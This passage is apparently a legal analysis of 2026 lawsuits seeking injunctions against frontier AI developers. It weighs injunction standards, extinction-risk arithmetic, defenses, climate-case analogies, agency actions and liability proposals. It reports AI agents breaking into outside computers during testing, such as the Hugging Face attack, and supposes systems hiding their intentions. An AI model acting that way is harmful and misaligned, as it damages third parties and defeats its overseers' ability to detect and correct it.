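A federal appeals court dealt with a less certain danger in *Reserve Mining Company v. EPA* (1975). The company was dumping mining waste with asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, which supplied Duluth's drinking water. The trial judge ordered an immediate shutdown of the operation, which employed about 3,000 people. The appeals court suspended that order within days. It later found that nobody could say whether the fibers in the water would make anyone ill, but that there was reasonable medical concern, so it gave the company a reasonable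 time to stop the dumping. A judge worried about AI could do the same, for example by giving a company six months to secure its test environments.

California's precedents are less helpful to plaintiffs. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), businesses near an airport sued over tanks of jet fuel that they feared would explode. The Court of Appeal held that fear of a future injury, even if reasonable, did not support a private nuisance claim. Their public nuisance claim also failed, because a private person can bring one only if they have suffered a different kind of harm from everybody else. Plaintiffs suing over the risk of extinction would face the same problem, since extinction would harm them in the same way as everybody else.

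The nonprofits may be able to get around the second problem. Their complaint seeks relief only under the UCL, so they seem to be citing public nuisance as the law the companies broke, not as a separate claim. They can then argue that the UCL's standing rule applies, and that losing money is enough to sue. The companies would say this evades the nuisance rule.

### Stopping the work before a trial

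A case like this could take years to reach a verdict, and an order that came after a catastrophe would be useless. Plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe before the verdict would normally ask for a preliminary injunction. Reports of the nonprofits' filing mention no such request, but Florida has made one in its own case against OpenAI.

The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off Southern California to protect whales and other marine mammals. The Navy had trained in those waters for 40 years without a documented sonar injury to a marine mammal. The Ninth Circuit had said that a plaintiff with a strong case on the merits needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, meaning harm that money can't repair later. The Supreme Court called that too lenient. A plaintiff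 has to show that she is likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without an order, that the balance of hardships favors her, and that the order serves the public interest.

California judges consider how likely the plaintiff is to win, and whether she would be harmed more without an order than the defendant would be by one. A stronger showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other. In *Butt v. State of California* (1992), parents stopped a bankrupt school district from closing six weeks early. Under that decision, a plaintiff must have at least "some possibility" of winning, however lopsided the harms, which is a very low bar for someone alleging a catastrophe. But a California appeals court held in 2000 that an injunction requires evidence that the harm is a realistic prospect, not just the plaintiff's fears about what may happen.

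Cost is another obstacle. In California, a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. A judge can excuse a plaintiff who can't afford the bond, but might hesitate if the order would cost five of the world's largest technology companies billions of dollars. State governments don't have to post a bond.

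### Posner's formula

Judge Richard Posner reduced the decision to an inequality in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor. A judge who rules before trial can make two mistakes. She can refuse an order to a plaintiff who turns out to be right, or grant one against a defendant who turns out to be right. Let P be the chance that the plaintiff wins the case, Hp the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd the irreparable harm to the defendant if she grants it. The expected cost of wrongly refusing is P × Hp, and the expected cost of wrongly granting is (1 − P) × Hd. She should grant the order if:

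P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Posner described this formula as a counterpart to Learned Hand's formula for negligence, and as a summary of the usual test, not a replacement for it. Judge Swygert dissented, partly because he thought Posner's formula gave a false impression of precision.

In a made-up AI case, the verdict is two years away and the plaintiffs have a 5% chance of winning. A halt until then would cost the companies $400 billion. Without a halt, their AI agents would do $1 billion of damage by breaking into computers. The expected harm from wrongly refusing a halt is 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million. The expected harm from wrongly ordering one is 0.95 × $400 billion, or $380 billion, so the judge should refuse.

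The calculation can also include a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills everyone before the verdict and that the order would have prevented it. This figure is a guess, but it is close to the lower of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's two estimates for mass death by 2030. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than federal agencies use to assess safety rules, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. The 1 in 1,000 chance therefore adds $80 trillion to Hp, which raises the left side to about $4 trillion, more than ten times the right.

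| What the judge counts | P × Hp | (1 − P) × Hd | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins only; 5% chance that the plaintiffs win | $50 million | $380 billion | Refuse |
| Break-ins and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction; 5% chance that the plaintiffs win | $4 trillion | $380 billion | Grant |
| The same dangers; 0.5% chance that the plaintiffs win | $400 billion | $398 billion | Grant |
| The same dangers, and a halt that costs a million lives by delaying new medicines; 5% chance that the plaintiffs win | $4 trillion | $9.9 trillion | Refuse |

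The extinction term makes the other numbers almost irrelevant, so plaintiffs would almost always get their order, however weak their legal claim. With a 5% chance of winning, they would get it if the risk of extinction were only about 1 in 10,500. If they also counted people not yet born, say ten thousand for each person now alive, a risk of about 1 in 100 million would be enough.

But the companies can make the same kind of argument, as the last line of the table shows. They could say that a delay would cause deaths by postponing cures, or increase the risk of extinction by letting a reckless foreign rival take the lead. The answer then depends on which side names the larger speculative number, and the judge has no good way to check either.

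A likelihood threshold prevents this by limiting which harms enter the formula. Under *Winter*, a harm with a 1 in 1,000 chance isn't likely, so the judge doesn't multiply that chance by eight billion lives. She counts only the harms that will probably occur, such as further break-ins, and reaches the first result in the table. The same test should apply to the companies' speculative losses.

The drawback of the threshold is that it ignores some substantial dangers. A judge who takes "likely" to mean more likely than not would give no weight to a 10% chance of catastrophe, though most people would refuse to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Ryan's idea from *Wilsonville* is a compromise. A judge could require a lower probability for a graver harm, but still insist on solid evidence for the figure and refuse to consider anything below, say, 1%.

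### When a judge did count annihilation

At least one American judge has weighed the possible end of civilization when deciding whether to grant an injunction. In 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a bomb takes enormous resources, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He wrote that a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," and that no one would then be alive to exercise the right to publish. He granted the preliminary injunction.

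The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information. *The Progressive* published its article two months later, and no catastrophe followed. Warren may still have been right about the risk, since unlikely harms usually don't happen. But the case shows that a judge can accept weak evidence of a loss's probability when the loss would be large enough. Warren's order also had support that the nonprofits lack, because a federal statute restricted the release of nuclear secrets and the government itself requested the order.

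### Other defenses the companies could raise

The companies could also ask the judge to abstain. California judges may decline to issue an order under the UCL if it would involve them in complex policy that belongs to the legislature or an agency, or require them to supervise compliance constantly. In 2007 an appeals court relied on this doctrine to end a lawsuit over whether nursing homes had enough nurses, because the state health department was responsible for enforcing the staffing rules. Deciding whether a new AI model is "more capable" than an old one looks harder than deciding whether a nursing home has enough nurses. A model may be better at programming and worse at conversation, and the companies would need to know in advance which changes would put them in contempt of court.

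The plaintiffs can answer that judges abstain in order to leave a decision to another body, and that no California agency has the power to stop a training run, even under SB 53. They could also offer a definition, perhaps based on the amount of computation used in training. Their request to bar AI systems from directing research poses less of a measurement problem, though a judge would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

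SB 53 might support a related defense, known as a safe harbor. In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't use the UCL against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But the court also said that the legislature doesn't permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. SB 53 sets conditions for developing frontier AI without declaring it lawful, so this defense probably wouldn't end the case.

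Free speech is a more serious issue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Judges are especially suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance. The companies would argue that a model's answers are speech and that a ban on better models is a ban on future publications. The plaintiffs would reply that training a model is conduct rather than speech, and that they object to what the systems can do, not to any opinion they might express. This reply is persuasive for agents that hack, since nobody has a free-speech right to break into a health database, but less so for a ban on every more capable model, including one that only writes better essays. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's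 output was speech.

The last major defense is that federal law overrides state law. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), states asked a federal judge to cap power companies' carbon emissions as a nuisance. The Supreme Court threw out the claim, which rested on federal judge-made law, because Congress had already given the EPA power over those emissions. Congress has not introduced comprehensive regulation of AI, as Australasian Lawyer notes, so AI companies have no comparable statute to rely on. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but a president can't normally cancel state law without authority from Congress. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that calls for companies to commission outside safety checks. The accord contains no sanctions, according to EconoTimes, so it is weak evidence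 that federal officials have taken over AI regulation.

Judges have handled some similar claims before. Plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit against OpenAI demanded safety measures that would "prevent the technology from surpassing human intelligence" before any further commercial deployment, the Daily Dot reported. In 2024, in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed a privacy complaint filled with general warnings about AI. He said much of it consisted of policy grievances unsuited to a federal court, and let the plaintiffs file a shorter one. The nonprofits, by contrast, have tied their warnings to specific break-ins.

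### Florida's request

State governments can sue more easily. They don't have to lose money before suing under consumer protection laws, and they can bring public nuisance claims on behalf of everyone in the state. Several sued OpenAI in 2026, mostly over harm they say has already occurred.

Florida sued OpenAI, and Altman personally, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable when the chatbot had helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and addicted children. It alleges deceptive and unfair trade practices and public nuisance under Florida law. It expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

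On September 28, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, the state's term for a preliminary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. The state also wants to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from using first-person language or prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. Uthmeier says the company can't properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

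The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and several later incidents, including an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack U.S. government websites. These happened after Florida filed its complaint and are a different kind of harm from those it alleged. A preliminary injunction is meant to protect a plaintiff from the conduct it is suing over. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge could order it to correct its advertising or check users' ages, but it is hard to see why that deception would justify controlling which models the company trains in California. Florida's nuisance claim is a better basis for controlling training, particularly if the state amends its complaint to include the break-ins.

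The judge had not ruled by November 13, Claims Journal reported. The nonprofits' day-old case had no ruling either, according to Bot Mutiny.

### The other states

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, in courts across the country. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and, according to Claims Journal, an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. No company can currently ensure that, so the order, read literally, would ban OpenAI from developing such models.

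California followed on November 16. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This claim is closer to the nonprofits' concerns than a claim about chatbot conversations, but it is still about a past event.

| Lawsuit | Harm said to have happened | Limit sought on future models |
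|---|---|---|
| Florida, June and September | Violence, suicide and addiction among users; the motion adds break-ins by agents | No new models without independent guardrails |
| Eight states, October | Users coached to harm themselves or others | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure alignment |
| Nonprofits, November | Break-ins by agents; resources diverted from other work | No more capable models; no research directed by AI |

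In all three cases, the alleged harm is much smaller than the danger the order would address. A past injury helps a plaintiff get into court, but it doesn't automatically justify an order about the future. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked unconscious could sue for damages but not for an order against future chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers would probably choke him again. The AI plaintiffs have better evidence of repetition, because the incidents in the complaint occurred within about four months of one another and the companies are still deploying agents.

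Evidence that break-ins will continue supports an order to prevent them. A judge could require a company to disconnect its tests from the internet, monitor its agents more closely or let outsiders inspect its controls, without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. She would have to find that more capable models are themselves the danger before freezing all progress, and the plaintiffs would need the catastrophe claim to support that finding.

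California's attorney general probably has the best chance of getting a strong order before trial. When a public body sues to enforce a law that authorizes injunctions and shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. In *People v. Uber Technologies* (2020), an appeals court applied that rule and upheld a preliminary injunction requiring Uber and Lyft to treat their California drivers as employees. The companies had said the change would force them to rebuild their businesses. The order never took effect, because voters changed the law less than two weeks later.

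### Would the companies welcome an order?

In its motion, Florida makes an unusual argument about the balance of harms, saying the defendants "have publicly endorsed" the injunction it seeks because OpenAI's leaders have called for government limits on AI. The state adds that they have asked the government to "tie them to the mast." Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said after Florida filed the motion that the company had put training of its strongest models on hold until it had more safeguards, Claims Journal reported.

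OpenAI's pause lowers both harms in Posner's formula. An order to stop harms OpenAI less if it has already stopped, and Florida is harmed less if the judge denies the order. But courts are wary of defendants who change their behavior only when someone sues, because they can change it back. A judge might therefore still grant a short order that holds OpenAI to its promise.

Pusateri also said that OpenAI wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company." This is a fair objection to Florida's motion, since rivals would keep working while OpenAI waited. It applies less to the nonprofits' lawsuit, where an order would bind five developers at once, though no others. Companies that want to slow down together may have a reason to prefer a court order to an agreement among themselves, because an agreement could get them sued. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI,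 Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

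## Are courts a suitable place to decide about AI risk?

The judges assigned to the 2026 lawsuits have to rule on them even if they think somebody else should decide how much danger from frontier AI is acceptable. Unlike a legislator, who can ignore a letter warning of extinction, a judge must answer a properly filed complaint, if only by explaining why the plaintiffs may not sue.

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined adjudication by each party's guaranteed right to present evidence and reasoned argument to someone obliged to listen. People would blame a judge who fell asleep during a hearing in a way they would not blame a voter who fell asleep during a political broadcast. Fuller also argued that because the parties can take part only by giving reasons, the decision must stand up to reasons too. Wagner and Sancho got written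 decisions from two courts even though few physicists shared their fears about the collider.

### What a lawsuit could uncover

Courts can also force companies to reveal what they know. In a process called discovery, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath before a trial. METR had only six days to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, on terms it had agreed with OpenAI. Lawyers suing over the same attack could question OpenAI's engineers for weeks, and a judge could punish the company for withholding documents.

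In the best-known example, Minnesota's lawsuit in the 1990s made cigarette companies produce more than 30 million pages of internal records, which researchers still use to study what the companies knew about addiction. Similar records from AI companies would be better evidence than executives' remarks in interviews, because they would show what staff told one another about the risks before a training run.

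But full discovery usually begins only if the case survives the defendant's first attempt to have it dismissed, and judges often keep trade secrets sealed. A settlement can also end the case before the public learns anything.

### Experts who work for one side

Richard Posner, the judge who expressed the test for a preliminary injunction as a formula, was pessimistic about how courts handle scientific evidence. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) covers dangers including asteroid strikes, global warming and artificial intelligence. In *Anti-Prognostication*, a review of the book, Stone (2005) reports that Posner thought the American legal system poorly equipped to deal with scientific risks. A lawyer's loyalty is to her client, and she coaches her experts to help "the team."

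Posner proposed a special science court without juries. A judge with some training in the relevant science would discuss the scientific questions at a round table with scientists chosen by a neutral procedure. He also wanted law students to show proficiency in a natural science. Stone liked the idea of the court but pointed out that Posner had not counted the cost of longer legal training, and had earlier wanted to cut law school to two years.

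Judges can already do part of this by appointing neutral experts or scientific advisers, though they rarely have, according to Schachtman Law's *The Role of the “Science Lawyer” in Modern Litigation*. One exception was the litigation over silicone breast implants, in which a panel of four scientists reported in 1998 that it had found no convincing link between the implants and several immune system diseases. Removing the jury would change nothing in the nonprofits' case, because California judges already decide Unfair Competition Law claims without one.

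Neutral experts would be harder to find on AI than on implants. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the defendants, and many independent researchers have taken public positions on the danger. The implant panel could also review studies of thousands of women, whereas AI researchers disagree about what would count as evidence of a coming catastrophe. *Science, Common Sense & Judicial Power in U.S. Courts* describes judges as gatekeepers who decide which expert claims deserve deference. Because experts are so divided on AI, the choice of who sits at Posner's round table could largely determine the answer.

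Posner's plan also conflicts with Fuller's account of why courts deserve trust. If the judge and her scientists work out the answer among themselves, the parties lose some of their control over the evidence and arguments. A judge could reduce the problem by letting both sides question the scientists, but this would bring back some of the coaching and combat that Posner disliked.

### Pulling one strand of the web

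Fuller worried most about problems he called "polycentric," or many-centered. He compared them to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others, and a harder pull creates a different pattern because some strands may snap. One of his examples was setting every wage and price in an economy by lawsuit. A court's decision to raise the price of aluminum would affect the proper price of steel, plastics and wood, and each of those changes would have further effects.

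Besides the large number of people affected, Fuller saw a deeper difficulty. Each possible ruling affects a different set of people, so a judge can't tell whom to hear until she knows what she will order. An order freezing frontier AI would have this problem. A six-month freeze might matter mostly to the companies and their investors. A ten-year freeze would also affect patients waiting for new drugs, power companies that had built plants for data centers, and governments worried about foreign rivals, few of whom would be in the courtroom.

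By contrast, two sides can use evidence about one company's conduct to argue whether OpenAI took reasonable care to isolate its agents in July 2026. Even a ruling on this question can have effects beyond the case. Fuller described a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the same reasoning applies to every crossing on the line, building all the underpasses might kill more people in construction accidents than the underpasses would save. Similarly, a ruling that OpenAI should have cut its tests off from the internet might make safety testing less realistic at every laboratory.

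Fuller accepted that the distinction is a matter of degree, since nearly all lawsuits have some hidden complications of this kind. Courts have also handled some very complex problems. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order requiring California to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of what its prisons were designed to hold. The order affected sheriffs, crime victims and the state budget, but the judges set only the target and let the state choose how to reach it.

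Fuller saw only "managerial direction" and contract as suitable methods for problems too polycentric for courts. For frontier AI, that would mean a regulator with the power to give orders, or an agreement among the developers.

### Two American courts that held back

In the Ninth Circuit's *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the young plaintiffs wanted the federal government to prepare a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and remove carbon dioxide from the air. The majority agreed that at least some of them had suffered real injuries, such as repeated evacuations from a flooding home. It then asked whether ordering the government to prepare the plan would help them and whether judges had the power to do so.

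The majority was skeptical on the first question because the plaintiffs' own experts thought that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not be enough and that the country had to transform its whole energy system. Lifson and Bustos (2020) objected that this doubt was inconsistent with *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which slowing the growth of emissions was enough. The majority had distinguished that case because it involved a state with a special procedural right.

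The second question decided the case. A plan would involve choices such as how much to spend on public transit, and a judge would have to assess the government's compliance for "many decades." The majority said it reached this result reluctantly. Judge Josephine Staton, dissenting, would have let the case go to trial because, in her view, the Constitution does not let the government willfully destroy the country.

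The order the nonprofits want looks simpler than a national energy plan, since it would mainly bar five companies from doing something. But when a company later asked the judge to lift the order, she would have the harder task of deciding how safe a new model must be, and she would face the same question again with each new model.

The U.S. Supreme Court described more practical limits on judges in *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut* (2011). Eight states, New York City and three land trusts had sued five power companies responsible for about 2.5% of the world's human-caused carbon dioxide emissions. They wanted a judge to cap each company's emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that judges can't commission scientific studies, invite public comments or consult regulators in other states, and have only the evidence the parties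 present. Federal trial judges also can't bind one another, so two of them could set different caps for similar power plants.

Ginsburg thought an expert agency should decide first and judges should then review its decision. Congress had chosen this arrangement in the Clean Air Act, and she held that it barred the states' federal nuisance claim even if the agency eventually declined to regulate. Her holding doesn't cover frontier AI, but her remarks about what judges can't do apply equally to a judge asked to cap the capabilities of AI models.

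Her confidence in the agency looks less justified in hindsight. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued limits for existing power plants in 2015, but the Supreme Court suspended them the next year, before they took effect, and ruled in 2022 that the agency had lacked the power to adopt them. Eleven years after the states lost their lawsuit because the issue was left to the EPA, the agency still had no such limits in force.

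### Courts that went further on climate

The European Court of Human Rights avoided part of the *Juliana* problem in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little to protect them from heatwaves. The court held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. The country had missed an earlier emissions target and had not set a national limit on its remaining emissions. The court let Switzerland choose the remedies, supervised by a committee of European governments.

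That restraint meant the court didn't have to design a climate policy, but it also made the ruling easy to resist. Within about two months, both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough. The Dutch *Urgenda* order was stronger because it required a specific percentage cut by a specific date.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, went further on the law but had even less power to enforce it. In an advisory opinion of July 23, 2025, it unanimously concluded that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A government that fails in this duty, for example by subsidizing fossil fuels, may be acting unlawfully and may owe compensation. The opinion isn't binding, but national judges can cite it.

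These rulings show that a court can reasonably reach a different answer from *Juliana*, and that a case can proceed even if it requires political choices. They are weaker precedents for AI than they seem, because the judges could rely on goals that governments had already accepted. The Paris Agreement mentions limiting warming to 1.5°C, and scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide would push warming past that limit. No treaty contains an agreed limit on the risk of losing control of AI, so a court that followed the same approach would have to invent one.

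### Slow cases and foreign developers

Climate cases have taken many years even when judges decided only preliminary questions.

| Case | Began | Ended or latest stage | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Electric Power* | 2004 | Supreme Court ruling, 2011 | About 7 years |
| *Juliana* | 2015 | Supreme Court refused a final appeal, 2025 | Almost 10 years |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Request to Swiss authorities, 2016 | European ruling, 2024 | Over 7 years |
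| *Suncor v. Boulder County* | 2018 | Supreme Court argument, October 2026 | Over 8 years so far |

If the nonprofits' case took as long as *American Electric Power*, it would end in late 2033. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would grow about a hundredfold in two years, so the evidence at trial might describe systems that nobody used any more. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction much sooner, but would have to do so before hearing most of the evidence.

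*Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) matters for AI in another way. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want oil companies to pay for local damage from climate change. The question before the U.S. Supreme Court is whether federal law prevents state-law claims over emissions that cross state and national borders, an issue *American Electric Power* left open. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed.

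Reports on the October 5 argument differed. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority as doubtful of Boulder's case, while *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) emphasized that some justices seemed skeptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments. The Court's reasons may matter more to AI plaintiffs than who wins. A ruling based on the Clean Air Act would hardly affect them, but if the justices held that the Constitution itself keeps states from regulating harms that cross borders, AI companies could use that argument against almost every state lawsuit about catastrophe.

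An American judge also has no power over a developer in China that does no business in the United States. She can, however, forbid a company under her authority to act anywhere in the world, so Google could not escape an injunction by training a model in London. But a freeze that binds only American companies might mainly change who builds the dangerous system.

### What federal agencies did in 2026

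The federal government acted much faster in 2026 than any of these courts. In June, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

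A judge would have had to explain such an order in writing, and the company could have appealed. The administration has been more secretive. In early November it was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging whether officials withdrew the models for a bad reason or let them return too soon. Officials can act faster than a court, but they can make the same mistakes.

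The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has discovery-like powers that it can use without first suing anyone. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency is relying on its existing authority over unfair and deceptive practices, which is better suited to investigating whether a company lied about its safeguards than to deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence.

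Judges would still have a role if an agency decided first. A company could ask a court whether the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, and the judge would compare the department's action with a statute instead of estimating the probability of extinction. Ginsburg favored having the agency decide before the courts.

### Suing companies for slowing down

Fuller's other method, agreement among the developers, has already led to a lawsuit. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in Northern California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani,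 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and the plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warns of catastrophe, saying AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety.

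The companies can reply that four executives expressing similar opinions in public is not an agreement. If the plaintiffs prove there was an agreement, safety will be a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that people accused of restraining competition can't defend themselves by arguing that competition is bad for the public, and it left that question to Congress.

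So a judge could penalize the developers for a slowdown without considering whether it made anyone safer, while the nonprofits are asking another judge to impose a much longer slowdown. The two rulings wouldn't formally conflict, since obeying a court order isn't a conspiracy. But each judge would see only her own part of the problem, as Fuller feared.

Amodei foresaw the antitrust difficulty and wrote that the government should mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. The Defense Production Act already offers one possible route. It lets the president approve some voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives those companies a defense against antitrust claims.

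### Making developers pay for near misses

Courts might not have to approve or forbid frontier AI if they made developers pay for the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it usually knows better than a judge how to do so. This fails for extinction, since no defendant could pay for it and no court would be left to order payment. Even for a smaller catastrophe, a company can't lose more than it has, which weakens that incentive. If a developer worth $1 trillion risked causing $80 quadrillion of harm, the figure used earlier for everyone's death, it could lose only 1/80,000 of that amount.

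Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts from this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He calls such risks uninsurable because no court could practically collect the compensation. He proposes that courts add punitive damages when a developer's system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse, so that the developer pays for the risk before a catastrophe happens. He would also hold developers liable for some harms without proof of carelessness and require them to carry insurance.

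In its simplest form, the extra charge for each accident would be:

(probability of catastrophe × size of the loss) ÷ expected number of smaller accidents

If a court treated the attack on Hugging Face as the only smaller accident to expect from a system, OpenAI would owe the whole expected cost of the catastrophe the system might have caused. The table gives that amount for two valuations of human extinction. The lower one is Posner's estimate of $600 trillion, which Stone explains. Posner doubled the world's population of about 6 billion as a rough allowance for future people, then valued each life at only $50,000, because people ask for very little money to accept tiny risks.

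| Chance that the system causes extinction | Loss of $600 trillion | Loss of $80 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $600,000 | $80 million |
| 1 in a million | $600 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $600 billion | $80 trillion |

The charge could be anywhere from negligible to well over half of the world's annual economic output. Posner meant his lower valuation only for very small risks, so he would probably reject it for the last row. But even at one in a million, the two valuations differ by a factor of more than 100, and no witness could prove which probability was right. Juries regularly award damages for pain, which nobody can measure either, but their mistakes rarely decide whether an industry survives.

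Existing law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If cleaning up after the attack cost Hugging Face $5 million, the punitive award would normally have to be less than $50 million. In California, plaintiffs must also prove malice, oppression or fraud, while Weil wants punitive damages available without any human malice or recklessness. His proposal would probably require legislation.

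The proposal has advantages over an injunction. The money would be due while the company and the court still exist, and developers could keep working if they found a safer method. Its usefulness depends on whether small accidents come before large ones. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that some do, but a system clever enough to hide its intentions might cause no small accident first, which would leave a court with nothing to charge for.

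### Questions a judge can answer

Judges are better placed to decide a case when someone else has already chosen the standard. In California's claim over the Hugging Face attack, a court would decide what OpenAI did and whether it took enough care, which is ordinary work for a court. Claims that a company advertised a chatbot as safe while knowing otherwise are also familiar, because a judge can compare the advertisement with the company's internal records. Under SB 53, a judge could check whether a developer had followed its own published safety plan without assessing whether the plan was any good.

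A judge would be much less qualified to decide whether faster medical research justifies a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Better evidence might improve the estimate, but she couldn't determine from it how much risk one group of people may impose on everyone else. Johnson's questions about the experts' honesty and past mistakes wouldn't settle that either. If legislators make this choice badly, voters can at least remove them.

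Nuclear regulation shows how legislatures and courts could divide the work. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a safety goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. A legislature could make a number like that binding, and judges could then hear evidence about whether a plant complied. SB 53 specifies how much harm makes an AI disaster catastrophic, but not the probability at which a developer must stop.
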